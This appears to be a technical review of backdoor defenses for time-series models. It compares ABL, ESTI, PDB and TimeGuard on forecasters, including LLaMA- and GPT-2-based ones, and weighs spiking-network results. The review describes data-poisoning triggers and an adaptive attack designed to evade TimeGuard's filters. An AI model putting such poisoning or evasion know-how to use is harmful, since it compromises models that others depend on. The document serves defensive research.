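| TwoPatterns | 86.1% | 93.6% | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Coffee | 83.9% | 54.2% | 76.9% | 29.5% |
| BirdChicken | 70.8% | 70.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |

The defense looks effective on ECG5000 and TwoPatterns, but the lower attack success rate on Coffee is misleading. Coffee has two classes, and in four of the six cases the defended model's clean accuracy is 46.4% (13 of 28 correct). A model that gave every clean sample the same label could get exactly that score. In two of these four cases the attack never succeeds, as would happen if the model never predicted the attacker's class, but in another the trigger still works every time.

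Dong and colleagues attribute the failures to tiny training sets of about 20 samples. With 10% poison, such a set has two poisoned samples, and the top 5% is one sample. If that sample is genuine, the defense trains the model to misclassify it, at first with ten times the normal weight.

Even the good results may not come from the unlearning, because the defender also continues training on most of the training set, and ordinary fine-tuning on that much data might have weakened the backdoor anyway. A comparison with plain fine-tuning would show how much the unlearning adds. It is also unclear where a real defender would get poisoned samples to isolate, because this attacker never touches the victim's training data. Dong and colleagues mention a poisoning ratio of 10%, which suggests that they added triggered samples to the data for this test. A victim of the attack would normally have only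 clean samples, so unlearning the 5% with the strongest responses could damage the model.

### ABL and ESTI on forecasters

On forecasters, Nguyen and colleagues tested ABL with a regression loss in place of the classification loss. They also tested ESTI, which Yu, Qi and colleagues introduced in 2025. ESTI repeatedly divides the training samples into a clean and a poisoned pool, using a threshold based on how their losses are distributed. It then trains a "trap" model that ties the suspected samples to a label of their own. The table also includes PDB, a method that doesn't use the loss to find poison. The FDER scores are averages over the three forecasters:

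| Dataset | Method | Random | Manhattan | FreqBack-TSF | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | ABL | 0.493 | 0.462 | 0.501 | 0.509 |
| PEMS03 | ESTI | 0.454 | 0.458 | 0.475 | 0.532 |
| PEMS03 | PDB | 0.693 | 0.708 | 0.652 | 0.639 |
| Weather | ABL | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.529 | 0.539 |
| Weather | ESTI | 0.569 | 0.672 | 0.663 | 0.507 |
| Weather | PDB | 0.841 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.827 |
| ETTm1 | ABL | 0.529 | 0.474 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
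| ETTm1 | ESTI | 0.637 | 0.541 | 0.607 | 0.551 |
| ETTm1 | PDB | 0.766 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.648 |

ABL averages 0.51 and ESTI 0.56. Only three of ABL's 36 results for individual forecasters are above 0.6, compared with 26 for fine-pruning. So ABL has almost no effect on forecasters, although it nearly eliminated TimeTrojan from classifiers.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a plot of FEDformer's training losses on the Weather dataset under BackTime. The losses on poisoned and clean samples converge within the first few epochs, so a threshold can do little to separate them. They suggest two causes.

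The first problem is that a forecaster predicts continuous values. A classifier can bring the loss on a poisoned sample close to zero by learning a single association, while genuine samples take longer. A forecaster can often get a fairly small error on clean data just by repeating the last reading, and learning the backdoor brings its forecast close to the attacker's target without matching it exactly. The model therefore doesn't learn either kind of window much faster than the other.

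The second is that windows overlap, so some have a tampered answer but no trigger in their input. These windows keep a high loss, even if the model quickly learns the ones that contain the complete backdoor.

Dilution by clean readings is a third cause, and it would affect ABL even without the other two. On PEMS03, the attacker overwrites at most seven of the twelve answer steps on about 107 of the 358 sensors, or at most about 17% of the values. Even if the model learned these values perfectly, the window's total loss would probably fall by only about a sixth. Normal traffic patterns are likely to cause larger differences in loss between windows, since quiet nights are easier to forecast than rush hours. ABL could then isolate ordinary nights and train the model to forecast them badly.

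### What the loss curves do and don't prove

The plot shows average losses for a single combination of model, dataset and attack. ABL depends on finding many poisoned windows among the 1% with the lowest loss, which is possible even when the averages are equal. On the other hand, the plot includes only the poisoned channels, so a defense that scores whole windows has an even weaker signal than the one plotted.

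Convergence also doesn't rule out a score based on learning speed, because losses that start apart and end up together must have changed by different amounts. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test E2ABL, whose loss-drop score measures this change. E2ABL's relabeling step needs classes, but a defender could skip that step and use the score on a forecaster, preferably for each channel separately.

Some evidence suggests that loss can help identify poisoned samples when the model is a forecaster. Nguyen and colleagues' own defense, TimeGuard, starts with a small pool of windows it classifies as clean and gradually adds more. In one test, they selected the new windows by loss alone, one channel at a time. On PEMS03, this version scored between 0.776 and 0.889 on SimpleTM under three attacks, but only between 0.448 and 0.529 on FEDformer and TimesNet.

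In this test, unlike in ABL, a low loss suggests that a new window is clean, because the model first trains on mostly clean windows. The result therefore doesn't show that ABL could work on SimpleTM, where ABL scores between 0.508 and 0.587 on PEMS03. But it does show that loss can be useful even with continuous targets and overlapping windows, since SimpleTM's training data has both. The published loss curves come from FEDformer, one of the two models on which selection by loss failed.

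Moving the training window 24 steps at a time instead of one would test the overlap explanation directly. Each insertion would then appear in only one or two windows, while the target would remain continuous. If ABL still failed with enough training data, overlap could not be the main reason.

The way ABL was adapted may also have contributed to the failure. On PEMS03, ABL took 35% less time than ordinary training despite its extra unlearning stage, which suggests that it trained for fewer epochs. That could explain part of its higher clean error.

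### Where ESTI succeeds

ESTI works very well in a few cases. On SimpleTM with the Weather dataset under FreqBack-TSF, it raises the attack error from 19.2 to 210.4 and the clean error by less than 2%, for an FDER of 0.946. Its FDER is 0.892 on FEDformer with the same dataset under Manhattan, and 0.853 on SimpleTM with ETTm1 under Random. These scores are far too high to be explained by ordinary variation between runs.

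However, the effect can reverse when FEDformer replaces SimpleTM. On the Weather dataset, again with FreqBack-TSF, ESTI then lowers the attack error from 9.4 to 5.2, so triggered forecasts follow the attacker's target more closely than they did without a defense. The FDER is still 0.500 because the score counts a negative attack gain as zero. The same thing happens under BackTime, where the attack error falls from 8.0 to 4.9. This may be because ESTI sometimes puts poisoned windows in the wrong pool and trains on them more intensively, but confirming this would require a count of the poisoned windows in each pool.

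ESTI is therefore risky to use without knowing the attack. It also needs trusted clean data, and on PEMS03 it takes 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

### PDB plants a second backdoor

Wei, Zha and Wu introduced PDB (proactive defensive backdoor) in 2024. The defender plants a backdoor that is stronger than the attacker's and easy to reverse, rather than trying to find the poisoned samples.

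On handwritten digits, for example, the defender could stamp a white bar on trusted images and raise each label by one, so that a 3 with the bar becomes a 4. Once the model is in use, the defender stamps the bar on every input and subtracts one from the model's answer. Suppose a 3 also contains the attacker's trigger for class 7. If the defender's backdoor overrides the attacker's, the model predicts 4, and subtracting one gives the correct answer, 3.

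For forecasting models, Nguyen and colleagues used a stamp with a constant value of −1 in normalized units over a stretch of the input in every channel. They added a small amount δ (0.001, 0.01 or 0.1) to the future values during training and later subtracted it from the forecasts. At the lower end, the shifted values are practically the same as the real ones, so the stamp mainly marks inputs for which the model should give a normal forecast.

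PDB has the highest average FDER of the ten adapted defenses that have a score, at 0.72 over the twelve combinations of dataset and attack. Its lead comes mostly from SimpleTM, where it averages 0.822 and fine-pruning averages 0.673. On TimesNet, PDB averages 0.613 and fine-pruning 0.585, but on FEDformer PDB does worse, with 0.726 against 0.794. PDB has little measurable effect on TimesNet with PEMS03, where its scores lie between 0.470 and 0.508.

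PDB also provides some protection against attacks outside the main comparison. On PEMS03, it scores 0.715 against the rebuilt version of BadTime and 0.690 against BackTime when the attacker poisons every channel. But it makes forecasts less accurate. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on unpoisoned PEMS03 data, PDB raised the clean error by 8%, compared with 4% for ABL and 1% for ESTI.

Nguyen and colleagues gave PDB the length of the attacker's trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know. They call this assumption unrealistic and report that PDB does substantially worse without it. One reason could be that a stamp of the right length, placed over the latest readings, covers the attacker's trigger, in which case PDB would work partly by erasing the trigger.

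Complete erasure doesn't fit the results, though. Lin and colleagues' clean FEDformer had an attack error of about 40 on PEMS03, so a defense that erased every trigger should produce a similar error on each model. Under Random, PDB's attack error is 26 on FEDformer, 20 on TimesNet and 118 on SimpleTM. Much of the backdoor seems to remain in FEDformer and TimesNet. SimpleTM's error is so high that the trigger probably still disrupts its forecasts, even though it no longer steers them toward the target. Testing PDB with stamps of different lengths and positions would show how much of its lead over fine-pruning depends on knowing the trigger's length.

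## TimeGuard: selecting clean data channel by channel

PDB, the strongest of the thirteen adapted defenses, needs trusted clean data and the trigger's length. Nguyen and colleagues designed TimeGuard to work without either. It runs during training, so it suits someone who trains a forecaster on data from a doubtful source, but it can't help someone who receives an already trained model.

For each channel, TimeGuard picks windows that look safe and trains only on those. It starts with a small pool and enlarges it as training continues, without trying to find every poisoned window.

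### A separate decision for each channel

Most filtering defenses keep or discard whole windows. On PEMS03, discarding a poisoned window also throws away genuine readings from the roughly 250 sensors that the attacker left alone. TimeGuard instead gives each window t and channel c a mask value m, which is 1 if the pair is in the pool and 0 if it isn't. The forecaster then minimizes

loss = Σ m(t,c) · error(t,c) ÷ Σ m(t,c)

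The loss is the average error over the pairs in the pool. Suppose the errors for three sensors in one window are 4, 6 and 20, and the third sensor has a mask value of 0. The loss for that window is (4 + 6) ÷ 2 = 5, and the third sensor's error has no effect on training.

The mask applies only to the training targets, so the model still receives every channel as input, including any triggers. In principle, masking the targets is enough to prevent the backdoor, because the model learns it only if it trains on both a trigger and the target that follows.

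### Two filters for the first pool

Two filters each select 20% of the windows in every channel, and the first pool contains the windows that both select.

The first filter uses a model that predicts backward. This model has the same architecture as the forecaster and trains for ten epochs. It receives the future part of each window in reverse order and tries to reconstruct the past part. The filter keeps the windows with the lowest reconstruction error. The idea is that the attacker's link from the trigger to the target doesn't have to work in reverse.

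How well this works should depend on the attack. Random always puts the same trigger before the same target shape, so a backward model could learn to reconstruct the trigger from the target. BackTime's trigger varies with the preceding data, which makes it harder to reconstruct.

The second filter excludes windows that resemble each other too closely. It measures the distance between two windows from the same channel as 1 − r, where r is their weighted Pearson correlation. The correlation is 1 if the windows rise and fall in the same proportions and −1 if they move in opposite directions. Each window's score is its average distance to its K nearest neighbors, where K is 20 or 32, and the filter keeps the windows with the highest scores.

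Correlation ignores the level of a series, which is useful against BackTime because its target keeps its shape but starts from a different reading each time. The weights emphasize the border between input and answer:

weight = exp(−(steps from the border)² ÷ 8)

A reading at the border has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.61 two steps away, 0.14 at four steps and 0.01 at six. When BackTime's trigger ends at the border, its four steps and the target's seven account for about 99% of the total weight.

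The following example uses windows of four readings, two for the input and two for the answer, with equal weights and K = 1.

| Window | Readings | Nearest neighbor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (poisoned) | 100, 100, 140, 100 | B | 0.03 |
| B (poisoned) | 300, 300, 340, 310 | A | 0.03 |
| C (clean) | 100, 110, 120, 130 | B | 0.52 |
| D (clean) | 200, 190, 200, 170 | E | 0.45 |
| E (clean) | 100, 120, 110, 90 | D | 0.45 |

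Subtracting each window's average from its readings gives (−10, −10, 30, −10) for A and (−12.5, −12.5, 27.5, −2.5) for B. Multiplying these position by position and adding the results gives 1,100. The squares sum to 1,200 for A and 1,075 for B, so r = 1,100 ÷ √(1,200 × 1,075) = 0.97 and the distance is 0.03. A filter that keeps the three highest scores would remove both poisoned windows, although their readings are about 200 apart.

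The filter can also remove common clean patterns. If the data included another steady rise, such as 200, 220, 240, 260, its correlation with C would be exactly 1. Both windows would score 0 and look more suspicious than the poisoned ones.

If the two filters selected windows independently, both would select 20% × 20% = 4% of them, or about 630 of the 15,700 in each PEMS03 channel. The forecaster trains on this first pool for ten epochs.

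### Growing the pool

Training then continues for 90 epochs, during which the pool grows steadily from 20% to 50% of the windows in each channel. In each epoch, TimeGuard chooses the pool again:

1. Score every window by its distance to its nearest neighbors outside the current pool, where the poison should be concentrated.
2. Take the windows with the highest scores as candidates, 1.25 or 1.5 times as many as the pool should hold.
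3. Keep the candidates with the lowest forecasting error.

With a factor of 1.5, 75% of the windows are candidates in the last epoch, and TimeGuard keeps two-thirds of them. It excludes the 25% of windows that aren't candidates, which have the closest neighbors, however well the model predicts them. With a factor of 2, every window would be a candidate by the last epoch, and TimeGuard would choose by prediction error alone. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a factor of at most 1.5.

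TimeGuard can fill a 50% pool without using the windows from which a model learns the backdoor most directly. Random insertions leave altered readings in about 65% of an attacked channel's windows, but only about 19% pair the whole trigger with at least part of the target. Many of the other altered windows have a genuine answer and do little harm. Those with a tampered answer but no trigger should stay out of the pool because of their high error.

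### A theorem about similar triggers

Nguyen and colleagues support the distance score with a theorem about when a backdoor succeeds. They replace the neural network with a kernel regressor, a simple model whose forecast is a weighted average of the answers in its training data. Each answer's weight is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the new input and the training input, and γ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

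For a triggered input x, let ŷ(x) be the forecast and T(x) the attacker's target. Then

‖ŷ(x) − T(x)‖ ≤ (N_bg · M · ε) ÷ (N_p · exp(−γσ²)) + L · σ

where

- N_p and N_bg are the numbers of poisoned and other windows
- M is the largest distance between T(x) and the answer of any window that isn't poisoned
- ε is the largest weight that any of those windows receives
- σ is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between x and the poisoned inputs
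- L limits how fast the target changes as the input changes.

The first term measures how strongly the other windows pull the forecast away from the target. Suppose there are 970 other windows and 30 poisoned ones, with M = 10 and ε = 0.001. If the poisoned inputs are close to x, so that exp(−γσ²) is 0.5, the term is 9.7 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.65. If they are farther away, so that exp(−γσ²) is 0.02, the term is 9.7 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 16.

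The second term covers differences between the targets. Under BackTime, for example, poisoned windows that start at different levels pull the forecast toward slightly different targets. Both terms shrink as σ gets smaller, so a tight cluster of poisoned inputs helps the attacker.

A small σ can guarantee that the attack succeeds, but the theorem gives only an upper limit on the attacker's error, so an attack with a large σ may still succeed. The theorem therefore doesn't prove Nguyen and colleagues' interpretation that successful backdoors tend to need similar poisoned windows.

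A kernel regressor also uses a fixed measure of similarity, while a neural network learns its own and can treat triggers that look different as the same signal. TSBA, for example, uses a different trigger for every series and still succeeds against sequence classifiers. The theorem's distance covers all 12 input steps, and the eight before a BackTime trigger hold genuine readings. Those readings can keep σ large even if the triggers are identical. TimeGuard's weighted distance gives them little weight, so it may work better than the theorem suggests.

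### Results in the main comparison

These are the average FDER scores over the three forecasters, with TimeGuard first and PDB second:

| Dataset | Random | Manhattan | FreqBack-TSF | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0.868 / 0.693 | 0.854 / 0.708 | 0.847 / 0.652 | 0.808 / 0.639 |
| Weather | 0.942 / 0.841 | 0.800 / 0.745 | 0.919 / 0.784 | 0.874 / 0.827 |
| ETTm1 | 0.881 / 0.766 | 0.849 / 0.681 | 0.736 / 0.663 | 0.652 / 0.648 |

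TimeGuard has the highest average in all twelve combinations, although its lead on ETTm1 under BackTime is negligible. It makes the biggest practical difference on TimesNet with PEMS03, where it scores 0.701 to 0.756, while no adapted defense scores above 0.508.

The BackTime result on PEMS03 also seems repeatable. TimeGuard had an average score of 0.807 in a second run, the unshifted control in the experiment on shifted traffic data.

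In that case, TimeGuard appears to remove nearly all of the backdoor from FEDformer. It raises the attack error from 10.8 to 41.2, close to the 39.9 that Lin and colleagues measured for a clean FEDformer.

Under Random, the attack error is much higher, at 100 on FEDformer and 174 on SimpleTM. This gives an even better FDER, but the trigger probably still disrupts the forecast, as with PDB on SimpleTM. Comparing triggered forecasts with the actual values would show how serious the disruption is. Nguyen and colleagues give only examples of this comparison, in which FEDformer partly recovers the true trend under BackTime.

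The paper's claim that clean errors stay within 5% of the undefended model's holds for the PEMS03 averages but not for ETTm1, where the average clean error rises by 8% to 18%. On unpoisoned PEMS03 data, TimeGuard raises the average clean error by 1.8%. The paper reports a largest increase of 3.5% for any forecaster, but its figures for FEDformer give 6.5%.

### Where other defenses do better

TimeGuard has the best score in 32 of the 36 individual cases. All four exceptions are on FEDformer:

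| Dataset | Attack | TimeGuard | Fine-tuning | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | BackTime | 0.582 | 0.687 | 0.694 (NAD) |
| Weather | BackTime | 0.883 | 0.942 | 0.942 (fine-tuning) |
| Weather | Manhattan | 0.843 | 0.820 | 0.892 (ESTI) |
| ETTm1 | FreqBack-TSF | 0.752 | 0.766 | 0.766 (fine-tuning) |

TimeGuard's only poor result is on ETTm1 under BackTime. It raises the attack error from 0.911 to 1.304 but also raises the clean error by 16%. Fine-tuning raises the attack error to 1.698 while raising the clean error by only 10%.

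Fine-tuning, NAD and ESTI all need trusted clean data, so these exceptions matter only to a defender who has some. That defender could also train with TimeGuard and then fine-tune the model, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### Which parts of TimeGuard matter

Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of TimeGuard one at a time on PEMS03. The average FDER scores are:

| Version | Random | BackTime |
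|---|---|---|
| Full TimeGuard | 0.868 | 0.808 |
| Whole windows instead of separate channels | 0.478 | 0.507 |
| Pool grows by forecasting error alone | 0.607 | 0.586 |
| First pool without the distance filter | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| First pool without the backward model | 0.865 | 0.796 |
| First pool without either filter | 0.852 | 0.799 |

TimeGuard stops working without channel-wise selection. The distance score is also essential while the pool grows, at least on FEDformer and TimesNet. SimpleTM does fairly well without the score, as the earlier results for selection by loss showed.

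Removing both filters for the first pool lowers the scores by only 0.016 and 0.009, which is small compared with the differences between two undefended runs. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless call these filters critical. A defender could probably leave out the backward model, which adds roughly 10% to the computation needed for training.

The ablations under Manhattan are less reliable because SimpleTM's errors in three rows are identical to FEDformer's, which is probably a copying mistake.

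### An attack designed to evade it

Nguyen and colleagues also adapted BackTime to attack TimeGuard's weak points. Their version adds two terms to the trigger generator's training objective. One makes the trigger easier for a backward model to reconstruct from the target, and the other penalizes poisoned samples that resemble earlier ones. They assume the attacker has a backward model trained on clean data.

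On PEMS03, TimeGuard's average FDER falls from 0.808 to 0.744. The attack errors show the loss of protection more clearly:

| Forecaster | BackTime, no defense | BackTime, TimeGuard | Adapted attack, no defense | Adapted attack, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 10.8 | 41.2 | 13.8 | 30.0 |
| SimpleTM | 9.1 | 36.6 | 10.7 | 22.4 |
| TimesNet | 22.7 | 40.1 | 21.5 | 39.3 |

Assuming a clean FEDformer would again miss the target by 39.9, TimeGuard removes about 62% of the adapted backdoor, compared with nearly all of the original. The attack error falls even more on SimpleTM but barely changes on TimesNet.

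Nguyen and colleagues take the adapted attack being slightly weaker than BackTime without a defense as support for their theorem. The evidence is weak, because the undefended attack errors on FEDformer and TimesNet are nearly the same as in the second run of ordinary BackTime, at 13.6 and 21.3. Only the SimpleTM results give some sign that varying the triggers weakens the attack.

This adaptive attack varies the trigger but always uses the same target shape, and the target carries about 60% of the weight in TimeGuard's distance score. A stronger attack could also switch between several target shapes, which could make the poisoned windows much less alike. The backdoor might then become less accurate, because the model would have more to learn.

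### BadTime and language-model forecasters

Most of TimeGuard's reported lead over PDB against the rebuilt version of BadTime is a mistake. The paper reports an FDER of 0.847 for TimeGuard and 0.715 for PDB, but TimeGuard's scores on the three forecasters (0.867, 0.918 and 0.756) are the same as its scores under FreqBack-TSF and don't match the errors in the BadTime test. Putting those errors into the FDER formula gives 0.763, 0.749 and 0.667, an average of 0.727.

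TimeGuard and PDB disrupt BadTime's trigger about equally well, with average attack errors of 38.1 and 37.9. But TimeGuard forecasts better on clean inputs. Its average clean error is 19.3, compared with 21.7 for both PDB and the model without a defense. FDER does not count this improvement.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested AutoTimes, a forecaster built on a pretrained language model. BackTime works especially well on the largest version, which uses LLaMA-7B. Without a defense, the attack error on PEMS03 is only 6.0. TimeGuard raises the attack error to 32.8 and increases the clean error by 2%. Its FDER is 0.899, compared with 0.847 for PDB. The results with two smaller language models, GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B, are similar.

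The attack error with TimeGuard is between 32 and 41 on all nine forecasters tested with BackTime on PEMS03, including three other architectures. The FDER varies much more, from 0.687 to 0.917, largely because the attack is more successful on some models. TimeMixer has the lowest FDER, but its attack error was already 21.1 without a defense.

### Training time

On PEMS03, training a forecaster with TimeGuard takes an average of 56 minutes, 1.58 times as long as ordinary training. PDB takes 51 minutes. TimeGuard does not slow the trained model's forecasts.

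The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the data because TimeGuard compares windows in pairs within every channel. On GBA, a traffic dataset with 2,352 sensors, training takes 6.2 hours, or 3.53 times as long as usual. GBA has about twelve times as many pairs to compare as PEMS03 and adds about thirteen times as much training time. To limit the computation, Nguyen and colleagues search for each window's neighbors once and reuse the results.

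TimeGuard also protects less well on GBA. Its average FDER there is higher than PDB's (0.698 versus 0.622), but on SimpleTM it scores lower than PDB (0.566 versus 0.612) and makes the model's clean forecasts 22% worse.

### Limits and untested attacks

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations. The first is that a fixed distance measure may work poorly when the data changes over time. They tested this on Exchange, a dataset of daily exchange rates for eight countries from 1990 to 2016. Under BackTime, TimeGuard averages 0.777 and PDB averages 0.667, but TimeGuard scores only 0.518 on TimesNet and makes its clean forecasts 24% worse. Smaller artificial shifts in the PEMS03 test data do less damage, with average scores between 0.751 and 0.806.

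The second limitation, which also appears in the toy example, involves common patterns. If an attacker's trigger and target look like an ordinary upward trend, TimeGuard must either discard many clean windows or keep some poisoned ones. TimeGuard does well against Manhattan, which uses real data as its triggers, but that attack was fairly inaccurate to begin with. An accurate attack with equally ordinary patterns would be a harder test.

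Attacks with a delay between trigger and target, like the one Liu and colleagues propose, could also cause difficulty. TimeGuard's distance score covers only about four steps on either side of the border. If the trigger fell just before the border and the target began seven steps after the trigger ended, the score would give almost no weight to the target. The trigger carries only about 39% of the weight, so two such windows could look quite different. Spreading the weights more widely would include the target, but also more genuine readings.

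No other group seems to have published a replication of TimeGuard or a newer defense for forecasters, although Nguyen and colleagues have released their code. Newer attacks have appeared. *Mind the Intention* (2026), which covers forecasts used to run electricity distribution networks, criticizes BackTime and BadTime for using simple, hand-designed targets and optimizing only the forecasting error. If attackers chose targets for their effect on the network, the target shapes might vary with the network's condition, and TimeGuard would have fewer close matches to find.

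## Whether the data or the tests explain the failures

A defense can fail on time series because of some property of the data, or because the researchers adapted it badly, chose poor settings or used a misleading score. Nguyen and colleagues mostly blame the data, arguing that clean channels dilute the poison and that training loss stops separating poisoned windows from clean ones. Researchers can test such an explanation by removing the suspected cause and checking whether the defense recovers.

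### Poisoning every channel

If dilution is the problem, a filter that scores whole windows should recover when the attacker poisons all the channels. Nguyen and colleagues ran BackTime on PEMS03 with all 358 channels poisoned. These are the attack errors, for comparison with the roughly 40 of a clean FEDformer:

| Forecaster | Channels poisoned | No defense | PDB | TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
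| FEDformer | 30% | 10.8 | 14.5 | 41.2 |
| FEDformer | 100% | 11.6 | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| SimpleTM | 30% | 9.1 | 26.7 | 36.6 |
| SimpleTM | 100% | 5.8 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| TimesNet | 30% | 22.7 | 25.9 | 40.1 |
| TimesNet | 100% | 21.5 | 32.5 | 35.8 |

These results can't test the dilution explanation because neither defense gives each window a single score. PDB doesn't try to detect poisoned windows, and TimeGuard evaluates each channel separately. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failures of Spectral, TED, TED++ and IMS to dilution, but they report no full-channel results for those defenses.

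The experiment does show that TimeGuard is weaker when every channel is poisoned. Assuming a clean SimpleTM would also miss the target by about 40, TimeGuard removes 89% of the backdoor when 30% of the channels are poisoned but only 24% when all of them are. The average FDER shows little of this decline, falling only from 0.808 to 0.748. TimeGuard may do worse because poisoned windows can enter the training pool from every channel instead of about a hundred.

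Running Spectral on the same data would be a useful next step, but poisoning more channels also changes the attack. The attack becomes more accurate on SimpleTM, and the average clean error rises from 17.6 to 21.4. A cleaner test would keep the poisoned data fixed and change only how the defense scores it. Nguyen and colleagues did this with TimeGuard, which stopped working when it selected whole windows. This result is the best evidence for dilution so far, but TimeGuard measures distances between raw readings, while the failed filters use activations.

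### Moving events in time

In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) tested several of the same defenses in a setting without clean channels, overlapping windows or continuous targets. They attacked spiking neural networks, whose units add up incoming signals over time and fire when the total passes a threshold. The data came from event cameras, in which each pixel reports an event when its brightness changes. The researchers divided each recording into 16 time bins and counted each pixel's events per bin.

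Their trigger moves all the events in a recording to new times without changing the number at any pixel. They tried three versions:

- **Concentrate** squeezes all the events into one bin. It succeeds on 63% to 100% of triggered recordings, depending on the dataset and network.
- **Front-load** moves the events into the first four bins and succeeds on 53% to 100%.
- **Shift** moves everything by eight bins, with events that run off the end returning at the start. It never succeeds on more than 22%.

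The attacker alters only recordings that already belong to the target class, so no labels change. The tests cover three datasets and two types of network, convolutional and transformer, with three training runs for each combination.

STRIP and Neural Cleanse each come in two versions, one of which ignores timing:

| Defense | How it treats time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP, rate version | Adds up each recording's events over time, then blends | Detects 1% of triggered recordings in all 18 cases |
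| STRIP, event version | Blends recordings bin by bin | Detects at most 2%, except for 8% in one case |
| Neural Cleanse, spatial version | Searches for a trigger that is the same in every bin | Flags the attacker's class in 2 of 18 models |
| Neural Cleanse, temporal version | Searches for a change in activity from bin to bin | Recovers a burst in all six settings |

The detection rates for STRIP allow 1% false alarms, so random guessing would also detect 1%.

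The rate version of STRIP and the spatial version of Neural Cleanse both failed because of how they were adapted. STRIP had to fail, because adding up the events erases the only difference between clean and triggered recordings. Neural Cleanse can't represent the trigger, and it probably raised its two correct flags because the attacker's class was unusually easy to reach with some other small change.

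The temporal version of Neural Cleanse suggests that searching along the time axis can work. But Riaño and colleagues didn't turn it into a detector, since they recovered one pattern per model and didn't compare classes. When they applied concentrate to clean convolutional networks trained on N-MNIST, the networks never chose the target class, which is some evidence that the burst reflects the backdoor.

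Keeping the timing wasn't enough to make STRIP work. Riaño and colleagues suggest that the clean recording's events hide the trigger, but this is doubtful for the concentrate trigger, which puts all events in one bin. If both recordings have the same number of events and the clean one spreads them evenly, that bin still holds 53% of the events in the blend, compared with about 6% in a clean recording. The network may have learned to respond only when the other bins are empty. Testing weaker blends would help check this.

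The results for shift are weak evidence about how well STRIP works, because it detects only working triggers, and a failed attack has none. The detection rate at 1% false alarms also can't show whether triggered inputs scored as unusually safe, as they sometimes did on forecasters.

Riaño and colleagues warn that the two versions of STRIP aren't a controlled comparison because they give the network different amounts of input. By their description, though, both blends contain the same total number of events. The rate version spreads those events into constant fractions of an event, which weren't in the network's training data.

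### What the filters missed

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both used activations averaged over time. At a 1% false alarm rate, spectral signatures found all the concentrate poison in the convolutional networks trained on N-MNIST and DVS-Gesture, but it didn't work reliably in the other four settings. Activation clustering found none of that poison in any setting. In the two settings where spectral signatures succeeded, the activations contained enough information to detect the poison, so activation clustering failed there because of the method or its configuration.

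The share of poisoned data may explain some of the variation. On DVS-Gesture, the attacker altered 48 of the 97 recordings in the target class. That is close to the 50% at which spectral signatures stops working, so small differences can decide whether the clean or the poisoned recordings look more suspicious. The defense's AUROC was 1.00 on the convolutional network and 0.26 on the transformer.

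These results show that filters can fail without dilution, since the trigger moves every event in the recording. Dilution could still be the main reason the same filters fail on forecasters.

Riaño and colleagues tested a much simpler detector, which computed the share of a recording's events in each bin and compared it with clean recordings. It caught all the concentrate and front-load triggers and 93% to 94% of the shift triggers. However, they chose the detector's features to match the changes these triggers make, and they acknowledge that an attacker could design a trigger to avoid it.

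### How similar event cameras are to sensors

Event recordings are like the data that sequence classifiers use because timing matters and each recording is a separate, labeled sample. But N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS are event-camera versions of still pictures, so adding up their events over time produces a recognizable image. DVS-Gesture, which records people moving, is closer to ordinary time-series data.

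Summing a heartbeat trace over time would leave one number per channel and destroy most of the information a classifier needs, so a researcher who adapts a defense to ECG data is unlikely to discard the input's timing by accident. The timing could still be lost inside the network, because many time-series classifiers average their activations over time before the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this in Spectral, TED and TED++ by flattening the activations instead.

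The comparison with forecasters is even weaker, because a forecaster has no classes, its windows overlap, and an attacker usually changes the values of sensor readings rather than their timing. The spiking study is therefore better evidence that a bad adaptation can ruin a defense than of how often this happened in the forecasting tests.

### Attacks that an owner might notice

In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, TimeTrojan lowers clean accuracy by 11 to 17 points:

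| Dataset | Clean training | TimeTrojan-FGSM | TimeTrojan-DE | TSBA-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicDigits | 86.2% | 72.3% | 69.1% | 83.5% |
| ECG5000 | 99.6% | 88.2% | 86.4% | 98.1% |
| UWave | 92.5% | 81.1% | 78.1% | 89.7% |

By comparison, the largest drop among the study's 14 attacks on image models is 6.4 points. An owner who expects 86% accuracy on ArabicDigits would probably investigate a model that reaches only 69%. Someone training a model for a new task might not know what accuracy to expect and could miss the problem.

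Six of the nine cases in the classifier comparison use TimeTrojan, which is easier to remove than TSBA-B. Against TSBA-B alone, the average attack success rate after the defense is 16.8% with ABL and 13.4% with E2ABL, compared with 6.7% and 5.1% over all nine cases. The choice of attacks therefore makes these defenses look better than they would against an attacker who tries to preserve accuracy.

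Testing only one poisoning rate, 10%, is another limitation. In the spiking study, poisoning 10% of the target class means altering 592 recordings on N-MNIST, 90 on CIFAR10-DVS and 9 on DVS-Gesture. The concentrate attack succeeds every time on the convolutional networks for the first two datasets, but only 16% of the time on DVS-Gesture. A percentage alone is a poor guide to the strength of an attack on a small dataset.

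The standard forecasting test uses 12-step forecasts, which favors the attacker because BackTime becomes less accurate as forecasts get longer. At 48 steps with no defense, its attack error exceeds 30 on all three forecasters. Nguyen and colleagues varied the forecast length and the usual poisoning rates only for TimeGuard, so it is unclear how the adapted defenses would do against weaker attacks.

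### Who ran the tests

*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, analyzed 183 papers by hand. For each one, it recorded details such as the datasets, model architectures, attacks, code availability, extra data and what the defender knew. Similar details make it easier to compare the three studies discussed here:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Riaño and colleagues |
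|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Sequence classifiers | Forecasters | Spiking classifiers |
| Main datasets | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Architectures | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Attacks | 3 | 4, plus BadTime for two defenses | 3 versions of one attack |
| Variation between runs | None given | None given | Standard error over three runs |
| What the study proposes | A defense | A defense | An attack |

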